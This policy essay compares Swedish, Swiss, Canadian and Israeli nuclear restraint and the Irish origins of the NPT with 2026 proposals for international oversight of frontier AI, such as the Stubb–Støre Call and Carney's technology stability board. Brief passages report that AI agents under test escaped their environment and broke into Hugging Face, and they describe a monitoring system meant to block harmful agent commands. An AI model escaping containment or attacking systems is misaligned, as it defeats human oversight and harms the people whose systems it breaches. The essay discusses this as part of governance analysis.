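Sweden's public debate began in 1954, when the commander-in-chief called for nuclear weapons. The Conservatives agreed. The governing Social Democrats split, and their women's federation under Inga Thorsson became the strongest opponent. Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, was at first in favour. In February 1956 he persuaded his party's board to postpone the decision, arguing that Sweden did not yet know enough and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks. The delay suited both camps because it gave opponents time to campaign and let supporters continue the technical work (Jonter 2019, *Getting rid of the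 Swedish bomb*).

In July 1958 parliament allowed FOA to do only "protection research", meaning research on how to survive a nuclear attack. What FOA did under that name is still disputed. The journalist Christer Larsson claimed in the 1980s that a small group had deceived parliament and prepared a weapon in secret. A government inquiry by Olof Forssberg found in 1987 that FOA had stayed within its limits. Jonter disagrees with both. He argues that parliament had never banned all preparations, but that FOA did exceed its limits a few times, for example when it commissioned detailed cost studies for a plutonium factory.

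Reactor delays were a more serious obstacle to Sweden's nuclear weapons programme than cost, which would not have stopped it alone. The programme depended on civilian reactors, and these were late. In 1959 planners expected the first weapon in 1966, but by 1962 they expected it in 1972. A 1962 military study estimated that 100 weapons and their carriers would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, about 5 percent of the defence budget if Sweden spread the work over ten years. The estimate may have been low, because the group that produced it favoured the weapons.

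Cheaper American fuel then separated Sweden's civilian and military programmes, and from 1965 the civilian programme no longer took military needs into account. The United States had cut the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run than heavy-water ones. Buyers had to accept inspection and promise not to use the fuel for weapons, and the spent fuel was a poorer source of bomb material than that from heavy-water reactors. In 1963 a Swedish scientist, Jan Rydberg, asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the low price had a political purpose. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb. In 2001 Jonter left the American motive open, but by 2019 he described the price cut as a measure against proliferation.

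Support for nuclear weapons was falling in Sweden at the same time. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes were in favour and 36 percent against, but by 1965 only 17 percent were in favour and 69 percent against. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, while the air force worried about paying for its new fighter. Officers also came to believe that the United States would defend Sweden. An American policy document of 1960 said that the United States should be prepared to help, but Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this.

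In 1966 the Swedish government refused to fund the next stage of weapons planning, which in practice ended the project. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970. It still had no reprocessing plant, no secure supply of heavy water and no aircraft ready to carry the bombs. FOA, the defence research institute, had handled about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its research, less than a tenth of what one weapon needed. In 1965 it estimated that production would take five and a half years from a decision to go ahead.

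### Switzerland's long study

The Swiss commission on nuclear energy started work in 1945. The next year, Karl Kobelt, the defence minister, told parliament that Switzerland was not planning nuclear weapons. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), a Swiss government history, calls his statement a "rather liberal interpretation" of the commission's secret instructions.

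On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, said publicly that the army needed the most effective weapons, including nuclear weapons, to protect the country's neutrality. But that October a senior official told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain lost their monopoly. France ended the monopoly in February 1960, but when the army's chief of general staff asked a month later to seek offers from the first three nuclear powers, the government refused.

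Swiss voters twice left the decision on nuclear weapons to the government, without approving the weapons themselves. On 1 April 1962, 65 percent rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons. On 26 May 1963, 62 percent rejected a proposal to require a referendum before the army could acquire them.

In November 1963, the Swiss army's planners estimated that a nuclear weapons programme would cost 720 million francs over 35 years using enriched uranium, or 2.1 billion over 27 years using plutonium. They wanted 50 bombs for the new Mirage fighters. In April 1964, the government asked parliament for another 576 million francs for those fighters, which it had originally priced at 871 million. Parliament investigated, concluded that the government had misled it, and cut the order from 100 aircraft to 57. On the day of the government's request, the chief of general staff had asked for 20 million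 francs for nuclear weapons research, but he received only enough for one expert.

Stussi-Lauterburg treats the Mirage affair, a budget scandal, as the turning point and finds only hints of American unease in the files he used. The Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) also mentions pressure from the superpowers. Foreign archives may hold more evidence of that pressure, but the affair explains the timing better.

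Switzerland signed the NPT in November 1969 but did not ratify it until March 1977. A secret committee worked to preserve enough knowledge to build a weapon if the treaty collapsed, for example because West Germany had acquired nuclear weapons. The committee met 27 times between 1969 and 1988, and its budget for 1970 to 1972 was about 68,000 francs. Its members discussed how to obtain uranium, unaware that the government already had over five tonnes in storage, even though a magazine had revealed this in 1958. The government ended the work in November 1988. Switzerland had no enrichment or reprocessing plant and was always at least several years away from having a weapon.

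### Why they stopped

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the American political scientist Scott Sagan grouped the explanations into security, domestic politics and norms, and argued that different explanations fit different cases. The table rates these three explanations, plus cost and supply, for each country. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Explanation | Canada | Sweden | Switzerland |
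|---|---|---|---|
| Allied protection | Strong: a formal alliance and American warheads | Moderate: officers expected American help without a treaty | Weak: neutral, with no promise of help |
| Cost | Weak: it already had reactors and uranium | Moderate: the bomb competed with a new fighter | Strong after the Mirage overrun |
| US control of fuel and technology | Weak | Strong | Weak, on the files seen so far |
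| Domestic politics | Moderate: the fight was over American warheads | Strong: the governing party was split | Strong in parliament, weak among voters |
| Norm against nuclear weapons | Weak in the early years | Moderate | Weak: it kept the option open until 1988 |

Paul (2000) argues in *Power versus Prudence* that security is the main factor in whether states outside the great powers seek nuclear weapons. In his account, they tend to forgo them in regions of low or moderate conflict and seek them where they have lasting enemies. Their choice also depends on how closely their security is tied to other states, because a new arsenal can alarm both allies and adversaries. Erlander reached a similar view in 1961, when he told his foreign minister that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. The theory fits Canada well. But Sweden and Switzerland both planned for a Soviet attack, and the Soviet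 invasion of Hungary in 1956 badly frightened the Swiss. Their region looks like one of moderate conflict partly because the Soviet attack never happened.

Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons because they have more to lose from sanctions and isolation. She studied East Asia and the Middle East, but her theory fits Canada, Sweden and Switzerland in that all three were open trading economies. However, Sweden and Switzerland were just as open in 1958, when their interest in a bomb was strongest. Trade can therefore help explain why a bomb would have been costly, but not why the Swedish and Swiss governments changed their minds.

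In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee gives more weight to international expectations, which can change how a government understands its own security. Swedish opinion turned against the bomb before the NPT existed, which supports her argument. Jonter includes stronger international norms among the causes in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010), but his 2019 list omits them. Switzerland fits her argument less well, because its voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons and its officials kept open the option of building them after ratifying the NPT. The Swiss government still wants voters to reject joining the newer United Nations treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons altogether (Swiss Federal Council, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative*, 2026).

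Individuals also mattered. In *Canada's Early Nuclear Policy*, Buckley (2000) warns against simple explanations and stresses chance and personality. Jonter finds it hard to imagine Sweden's reversal without Erlander. But Erlander's delay led to restraint because fuel prices, military opinion and the public mood all changed while he waited. If American fuel had stayed expensive, the same delay could have brought Sweden closer to a bomb, because research continued. The three changes came within a few years of one another, so the Swedish case cannot show which was decisive.

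### Israel, without a protector

Israel began its programme in the 1950s, when its government feared for the country's survival. France helped it build a reactor and a plutonium plant near Dimona, and Norway sold it heavy water. According to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), the sale came without safeguards, and Swedish planners hoped for the same terms. Most historians think Israel had its first usable weapons by about 1967.

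Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Officially, it says it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. According to the historian Avner Cohen's reconstruction, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding when they met in Washington in 1969. The United States would stop pressing Israel to join the NPT, and Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce one. Israel could therefore keep its arsenal and its relationship with the United States.

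The lack of a protector cannot explain Israel's choice by itself, because Switzerland had none either. Unlike Switzerland, Israel fought wars with its neighbours in 1948, 1956 and 1967. The supply of technology also mattered. American conditions could shape Sweden's programme because Sweden wanted American fuel and missiles, but they had less effect on Israel while France was willing to sell it a reactor.

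### How far does this carry over to AI?

Sweden gave up a weapon it could probably have built in under six years. A Swedish bomb from 1971 would still have worked in 1980, even if the superpowers had built better ones. Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland have no comparable option in frontier AI. Even the Swiss supercomputer Alps would need years for one frontier-scale training run. These countries would give up little by promising to stay below the frontier, unless the limit were set very low. Their promise would also matter less to the United States and China than Sweden's did to Washington, which feared that a Swedish bomb would lead other countries to build their own.

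Sweden also kept its nuclear power industry, and the NPT protects peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The civilian and dangerous uses of AI are much harder to separate, because one training run can produce a model that writes business software and also finds ways to break into it. The Swedish government was the only possible customer for a Swedish bomb, so it could end the project by refusing a budget request. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has customers and foreign investors who would lose money if a treaty stopped its work.

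Governments also don't agree on an AI equivalent of fissile material. Every nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the amount needed changes slowly, so inspectors can count kilograms for decades. Chips are the closest substitute, but the number needed for a given capability keeps falling, and a finished model is easy to copy. The United States could sell light-water reactors because they were good for producing electricity and hard to use for making bombs. The H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules, is somewhat similar because it is better at running models than training them, but a large enough cluster of H20s can still train one.

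The American fuel offer is the part of the Swedish case most useful for designing AI agreements. The United States made the permitted technology cheaper than the one that could have led to a bomb, and required inspections in return. Guaranteed access to approved models and chips could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement. The Israeli case suggests that such an offer is less effective when another supplier asks for less in return, and Chinese open-weight models could weaken an American offer in this way today. Countries also have to believe that the United States will keep its promise, which is harder since the June 2026 suspension.

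Switzerland's hesitation over West Germany suggests that these countries will watch one another as well as the great powers. Canada might accept a limit on AI more easily if Japan, South Korea and France accepted it too. Signing an agreement might not end a country's preparations, since the Swiss committee continued for eleven years after ratification.

An AI agreement could face almost the same problem Sweden had with protection research. An AI safety institute has to draw out a model's dangerous abilities to test for them, and its staff may need to train models to understand how those abilities arise. The same work would keep a country's engineers ready to resume development if the agreement failed. A treaty would have to define which experiments count as safety research, and Swedish politicians and officials were still arguing over a similar definition four years after parliament voted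 for it.

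## Can small states start a treaty that great powers then join?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of a proposal by Ireland, a country of fewer than three million people with no nuclear programme. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, took the idea to the United Nations in 1958. Ten years later the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty, which suited them because it kept other countries from getting weapons that both already had. Sweden and Switzerland eventually signed it.

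A Canadian campaign against landmines in the 1990s also produced a treaty, but it required the great powers to give up their own weapons, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. An agreement to limit frontier AI would have the same problem, since American and Chinese companies would have the most to give up.

### Four years of Irish drafts

Aiken wanted to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons while the three that had them argued about disarmament. In October 1958 he asked the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to support a study of the danger. Delegates voted separately on one paragraph of his draft, which warned that more nuclear states would raise tensions and make disarmament harder. Nobody voted against it, but more than half abstained. Aiken then withdrew the draft, probably because he preferred to leave the principle unopposed rather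 than risk a weak vote on the whole text. He submitted a new version in each of the next three years.

| Year | What the text asked for | Vote | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Draft: a committee to study the danger | 37 to 0, with 44 abstentions, on one paragraph | Abstained | In favour |
| 1959 | Resolution 1380: disarmament negotiators should consider an agreement with inspections | 68 to 0, with 12 abstentions | In favour | Abstained |
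| 1960 | Resolution 1576: states should hold back voluntarily until there is a permanent agreement | 68 to 0, with 26 abstentions | Abstained | In favour |
| 1961 | Resolution 1665: all states should try to secure a permanent agreement | Unanimous | In favour | In favour |

The superpowers swapped positions twice before they agreed, mostly because of American weapons in Europe. NATO had decided in December 1957 to store American warheads there, and Washington feared that the 1958 draft would lead to a ban on this. The 1959 text addressed this concern by asking nuclear powers not to hand over "control" of their weapons, so the United States could keep warheads in West Germany as long as Americans had custody of them. The Soviet Union abstained because the wording allowed this. France, three months away from its first nuclear test, also abstained.

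In 1960 Aiken and his co-sponsors asked for immediate restraint, before any agreement on inspections. The United States objected that nobody could check such a promise. It was also considering a nuclear force shared among NATO allies, which a strict reading of the text might have ruled out. The Soviet Union now voted in favour, although the text still included the word "control". An immediate halt would have been more awkward for the United States than for the Soviet Union, which had no plans to share its weapons.

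The 1961 resolution dropped the voluntary halt. It called for a treaty in which nuclear states would not give up control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them. The new Kennedy administration worried more about the spread of nuclear weapons than Eisenhower's had. Each superpower could also interpret "control" in its own way. Washington thought a shared NATO force would still be legal if Americans kept a veto over its use, while Moscow hoped a treaty would prevent such a force.

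A Swedish resolution adopted on the same day asked on what terms countries would agree not to make nuclear weapons or host them for others. The United States voted against it because the part about hosting threatened American bases, and it passed by 58 votes to 10 with 23 abstentions. Aiken got unanimity on almost the same subject by leaving out what Washington could not accept.

### What the superpowers wrote themselves

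The first two articles of the NPT contain the bargain Ireland proposed. Nuclear states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, and other states promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, a phrase close to Ireland's 1961 wording.

The rest took seven more years, largely because of the argument over a shared NATO force. American and Soviet diplomats settled it privately in late 1966. The United States gave up the idea of sharing ownership of the weapons, and the Soviet Union accepted wording that did not mention warheads stationed abroad under American custody. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967 but left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

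The superpowers' draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured them. It defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1967, which fixed the number at five. It also required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, whereas the 1959 resolution had referred to an agreement subject to inspection and exempted no one. The draft mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, but pressure from Mexico and others turned it into an obligation to negotiate. Other countries also won stronger language on peaceful nuclear energy and a conference every five years to review the treaty.

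Ireland was the first country to ratify. France and China, the other nuclear powers the treaty recognised besides Britain, joined only in 1992.

It is hard to say how much the treaty depended on Aiken. China's first nuclear test in 1964 and Soviet fear of a West German bomb gave the superpowers reasons to want one anyway. But the Irish resolutions supplied the treaty's basic exchange of promises, and the votes on them showed which wording each side would accept.

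### Why the landmine treaty ended differently

In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Talks under an existing UN convention had produced only weak limits because any participant could block a stronger text. The Canadian process was open to states that already wanted a ban, and the final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. Campaign groups had spent years publicising what mines did to civilians, which made it politically damaging for a government to argue for keeping them.

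At the Oslo talks on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, the United States asked for a delay, an exception for Korea and another for mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. Canada and Switzerland are members, but Israel and Singapore have not joined.

Axworthy got the landmine treaty, a stricter text, in little more than a year, while Aiken needed three years to get a non-binding resolution. But Aiken's proposal let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear arsenals, and he changed it whenever either objected. The landmine treaty would have required the United States, Russia and China to destroy weapons they still planned to use.

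A landmine ban can do a lot of good without the great powers, because mines harm people where armies lay them. A country that clears its fields is safer whether or not China has signed. But a dangerous AI model trained in California or Beijing could affect people anywhere, and a ban among countries that were not going to train one would do little to prevent that.

A treaty without great powers can also lose its smaller members. Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because Russia had never joined and Finland wanted mines to defend its border. Estonia and Latvia had left a few weeks earlier for the same reasons. All three were soon among the first to sign a new appeal on AI, which Finland's president helped launch.

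### The Call of September 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) began with warnings from inside the AI industry. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. He contacted other leaders before the General Assembly met, and on 21 September he and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the appeal. The text, which Stubb's office published with the signatories' names, makes three requests.

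- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they release a model and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and consider founding an international institution. It would write standards, make it possible to check that others follow them, and call governments together when models pass certain thresholds of capability.

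The first request depends on governments more than its wording suggests, because one company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. The third request is the most ambitious, but *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the text is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (The Straits Times) notes that the text also contains no request to slow down.

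Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb would also prefer a body like the IAEA within the United Nations. But he told Politico that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN label, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, would also take up the proposal.

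### Who signed

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release from the Finnish president's office. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other countries are Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

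Press totals differ partly because journalists counted different things. DCNews reports 22 states, apparently counting every leader as a country. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) is right only if the European Union counts as a country. Leaders of other countries could also endorse the text later, so later lists may be longer.

Canada and Singapore signed the Call on the first day, while Switzerland and Israel did not. The launch list doesn't cover later endorsements, so either country may have endorsed it since. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he signed because the risks cross borders. Since neither the United States nor China was on the list, he did not have to side with one against the other.

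Britain and France did not sign either. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that the British prime minister preferred to work on safety standards through the G20. It suggests France may have wanted to lead its own text instead. The French-led Paris statement in November, which Canada also signed, is consistent with that suggestion.

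### Washington's answer and the months since

The closest thing to an American response came two days after the launch, at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, describes China as taking the opposite position. Kratsios was not replying to the Call, but his government seems very unlikely to accept an institution that sets standards and verifies them.

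The United States did agree with China that week on a narrower arrangement for dealing with AI incidents. It therefore objects more to a global authority than to international commitments in general. It might accept the Call's request to share incident reports, but it is much less likely to accept the request for an institution.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call and urged member states to explore the institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In the General Assembly's debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the New York review.

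Later steps have been small. Urke (2026) reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy by October. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* to explore cooperation on testing models and making international rules more compatible. This gives Norway a way to work with Britain, which had not signed at the launch.

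Switzerland may pursue some of the same aims without signing. Its government opposed a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern, as Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports. Six days later it was willing to accept other motions asking it to seek minimum standards for the most capable models and to support independent evaluation and verification, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. Parliament still has to vote on these motions.

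### Is this the Irish draft again?

Like Aiken's first draft, the Call is cautious. Both came from small states at the United Nations, described a danger and asked governments to look into a remedy without committing them to one. The Call's sponsors want an institution before a treaty, as happened with the IAEA, which opened in 1957 and only later took on the job of checking compliance with the NPT. But the IAEA grew out of an American proposal and had American support.

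The Call is a statement for leaders to sign, while Aiken's draft was a resolution for governments to vote on. Delegations had to take a position on the draft and usually explained it, so Aiken learned something from each abstention. A government can ignore the Call without giving a reason. To repeat his method, Norway and Finland would have to put a text to the General Assembly and revise it after each vote. They would also start with less support. Even in 1958, 37 of the 81 members (46 percent) supported Aiken's paragraph, while the Call's launch list includes about 10 percent of today's members. The comparison is a little unfair because voting for a paragraph takes less effort than joining a leaders' statement before its launch.

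The Call also has nothing like Aiken's simple exchange of promises. It addresses companies, governments and the UN at once, and it forbids nothing. Most of the oversight it proposes would fall on American and Chinese companies, whose governments did not sign. In this respect it is closer to the landmine treaty, though it is far less demanding.

At the Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested an approach closer to Ireland's. ChannelNews quotes him proposing that states begin with narrow agreements that every member can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. His company has an interest in which rules governments choose, but this one would require very little change from the United States and China because both have already renounced biological weapons. It would also barely restrict frontier development. A rule against giving the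 most capable models to other countries would be more like the NPT but harder to agree on, because Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

Speed is the other difficulty. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather the European Union and the United States enforced their existing laws, with heavy fines or prison sentences for executives. The Irish case supports him on timing, since the NPT came into force more than eleven years after Aiken's first draft. Sweden's bomb project moved slowly enough for diplomacy to keep up. If the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 170,000 in eleven years,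 and any threshold set at the start of negotiations would be useless by the end.

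## How did Canada come to propose a global AI safety board?

Canada signed the September 2026 Call for an international AI institution, but the text left open how such a body would work. A week earlier Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations to governments. Carney chaired the FSB for seven years, so he knows how much it can do without legal powers.

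Canadian AI policy began in 2017 with money for researchers. The government then tried to regulate AI companies, failed to pass its law, and turned to building up a national industry.

### Research money, then a failed law

In 2017 Canada became the first country with a national AI strategy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. To keep researchers in Canada, the government gave CIFAR C$125 million, mainly for its research chairs and three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, where Richard Sutton worked; Mila in Montreal, which Yoshua Bengio had founded; and the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Geoffrey Hinton advised. The strategy put no duties on companies, and OCAD University's Cultural Policy Hub describes it as mostly about research and talent.

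Canada first attempted to create an international AI body a year later, in 2018, when it and France proposed an expert panel modelled on the one that reviews climate science. The United States refused to join until 2020 because it feared heavy regulation, then joined partly to counter China. The Global Partnership on AI began that June with 15 members, including Singapore, and expert centres in Montreal and Paris. It produced research but had no power over companies or governments. In 2024 its members merged it with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

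In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. David Lametti, who was then justice minister and is now Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the bill was "edging more towards the European model". It would have put duties on the makers and operators of "high-impact" systems but left the definition of those systems to later regulations. ChatGPT appeared five months later, and in late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models. Critics found the bill vague and complained that the government had drafted it without consulting the public. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session.

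By then the government had set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Britain and the United States already had similar bodies. The institute survived because it did not depend on the bill. But it has no law to enforce, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### Carney's policy for middle powers

Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025, during a trade war with the United States. In his speech at Davos in January 2026, he argued that middle powers had to act together or others would decide for them. He did not want countries to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the superpowers and the giant cloud companies. He proposed "variable geometry", in which governments form a different coalition for each issue. The next month Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance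 to share AI models, computing and research, and agree on how to evaluate models.

The new national strategy, AI for All, followed on 4 June. It promises another C$50 million for the safety institute, a certificate for trustworthy AI products, and work with frontier companies to protect Canadians from cyber and national-security threats. But its main goal is to get people to use AI. The government wants to raise the share of businesses using it from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 (Government of Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). The strategy also cites a survey in which half of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity, and it aims to make AI safe enough for people to trust and adopt. Its chapter on alliances contains nothing resembling a global safety board. Eight days after the strategy came out, the American order suspending access to Anthropic's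 newest models strengthened the case for sovereignty.

### Why the idea came in September

Several warnings came within a few weeks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 31 August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and runs the Bank of England, sent the G20's finance ministers a letter about frontier AI. *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that Bailey found many countries had no procedures for managing the release of advanced models. In the second week of September, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development.

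Carney made his proposal on 14 September in a Bloomberg interview, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Carney propone organismo globale per la stabilità tecnologica per l'IA*. Evan Solomon, his AI minister, discussed AI safety with G20 ministers that Friday and the proposed board with G7 ministers the following Tuesday. In November, Carney raised global AI rules with President Xi Jinping. The Canadian account of that meeting includes a promise of closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) points out.

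### How the Financial Stability Board works

G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in London in 2009, after banks in one country had brought down banks in others. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The United States, China, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland belong, while Israel takes part only in a regional group. The board's members decide by consensus, and its charter creates no legal obligations.

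The FSB looks for weaknesses in the financial system, agrees on standards with its members and then checks whether they have adopted them. In 2015, when Carney was chair, it set out how much capital and debt the largest banks needed so that investors rather than taxpayers would pay for a failure. Members then had to write this into their own rules, though the FSB cannot fine a bank or a government.

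In an FSB peer review, officials from several members examine another member's rules. They collect answers to a questionnaire, discuss a draft report with the other members and publish it with recommendations. Switzerland underwent a review after Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023. The reviewers recommended stronger powers for the Swiss financial regulator, but only Switzerland could grant them. For years, the FSB had listed Credit Suisse among the banks whose failure would threaten the world economy, but the stricter standards for those banks did not prevent its collapse.

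This soft method works as well as it does because national regulators can demand a bank's records, restrict its business or withdraw its licence. Schwab and colleagues found that few governments have similar powers over AI developers. An AI board could recommend a test, but in most countries no regulator could make a company take it.

The FSB has already drafted 12 recommended practices for banks and other financial companies that use AI, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. It did not design them for the risks of frontier models, as FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) notes.

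The American government likes this work. Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said at an FSB event in July that the final version would be an American contribution to the G20. But in September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The United States may therefore accept voluntary guidance from an institution it already belongs to while opposing the new one Carney wants.

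### What testing before release would add

Solomon has described something more ambitious than an FSB for AI. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, he said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. The FSB does not inspect individual banks, so a board that examined individual models would be closer to an agency that approves medicines.

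The board could employ its own testers, or it could agree on tests for national safety institutes to run. The second option would be cheaper and would give the Canadian institute a clear job. But other governments would have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American model, and a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese one. Governments could repeat some of the tests on each other's models, though companies would worry about protecting their secrets and American export controls might hinder this.

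The board would also need a way to act on test results. If it found that a model helped untrained people make a biological weapon, it might publish a warning, ask the developer to wait or tell governments to block the release. Only the last would reliably stop a company that disagreed. An open-weight model would have to be tested before its release.

Even compulsory testing before release would miss some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late. To catch such cases, the board would need information about models that companies use only internally, and perhaps about training runs still in progress. Bailey wants more testing before and after release and better incident reporting, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst*.

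| | Financial Stability Board | Proposed technology stability board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Authorities from 24 countries and territories, the EU and international bodies | Undecided; Canada has talked to G7 and G20 ministers and raised AI rules with China |
| Legal force | None of its own | Undecided |
| Main work | Monitors risks, agrees standards, reviews members | Evaluating models before release, in Solomon's description |
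| Who examines companies | National regulators | Undecided |
| After a bad result | Published recommendations, which national regulators may enforce | Undecided |

### Still unconfirmed in December

On 3 December Solomon said that "we need to set something up very quickly". When reporters asked whether the board would definitely exist, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, Global News (2026) reported. Days earlier, an apparent attack on federal computer systems, which the government said had involved AI, had affected some 125,000 documents in an online export-control system. The attack strengthened his case for urgency, but a board with access to unreleased models would itself be a tempting target.

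Carney has also described a more modest goal. At a summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and said that countries should "at a minimum" develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. The United States might accept sharing incident reports, but it would be much harder to persuade President Trump to accept testing before release. He told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

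The UN and Britain have their own plans. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, the UN secretary-general asked member states after a summit in Barbados to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, wants an AI "pact" at the leaders' summit in Manchester that November. According to Politico reporting relayed in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, few people know what form the pact would take, and the British prime minister hopes to repeat Gordon Brown's success in strengthening financial regulation through the G20 after the 2008 crisis. The FSB came out of Brown's summit, so the British presidency is probably Carney's best chance, though it would mean waiting almost a year for something that Solomon calls urgent.

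### What LawZero is meant to build

On 16 September, two days after Carney's interview, Solomon announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Canada's share is C$150 million, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Unlike the agents most companies are building, which pursue goals and take actions, Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. One part would propose explanations for the data it has seen, and another would use those explanations to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI could also supervise an agent. Before the agent ran a command on a company's server, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the command would cause harm, and other software would block the command if the chance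 was too high.

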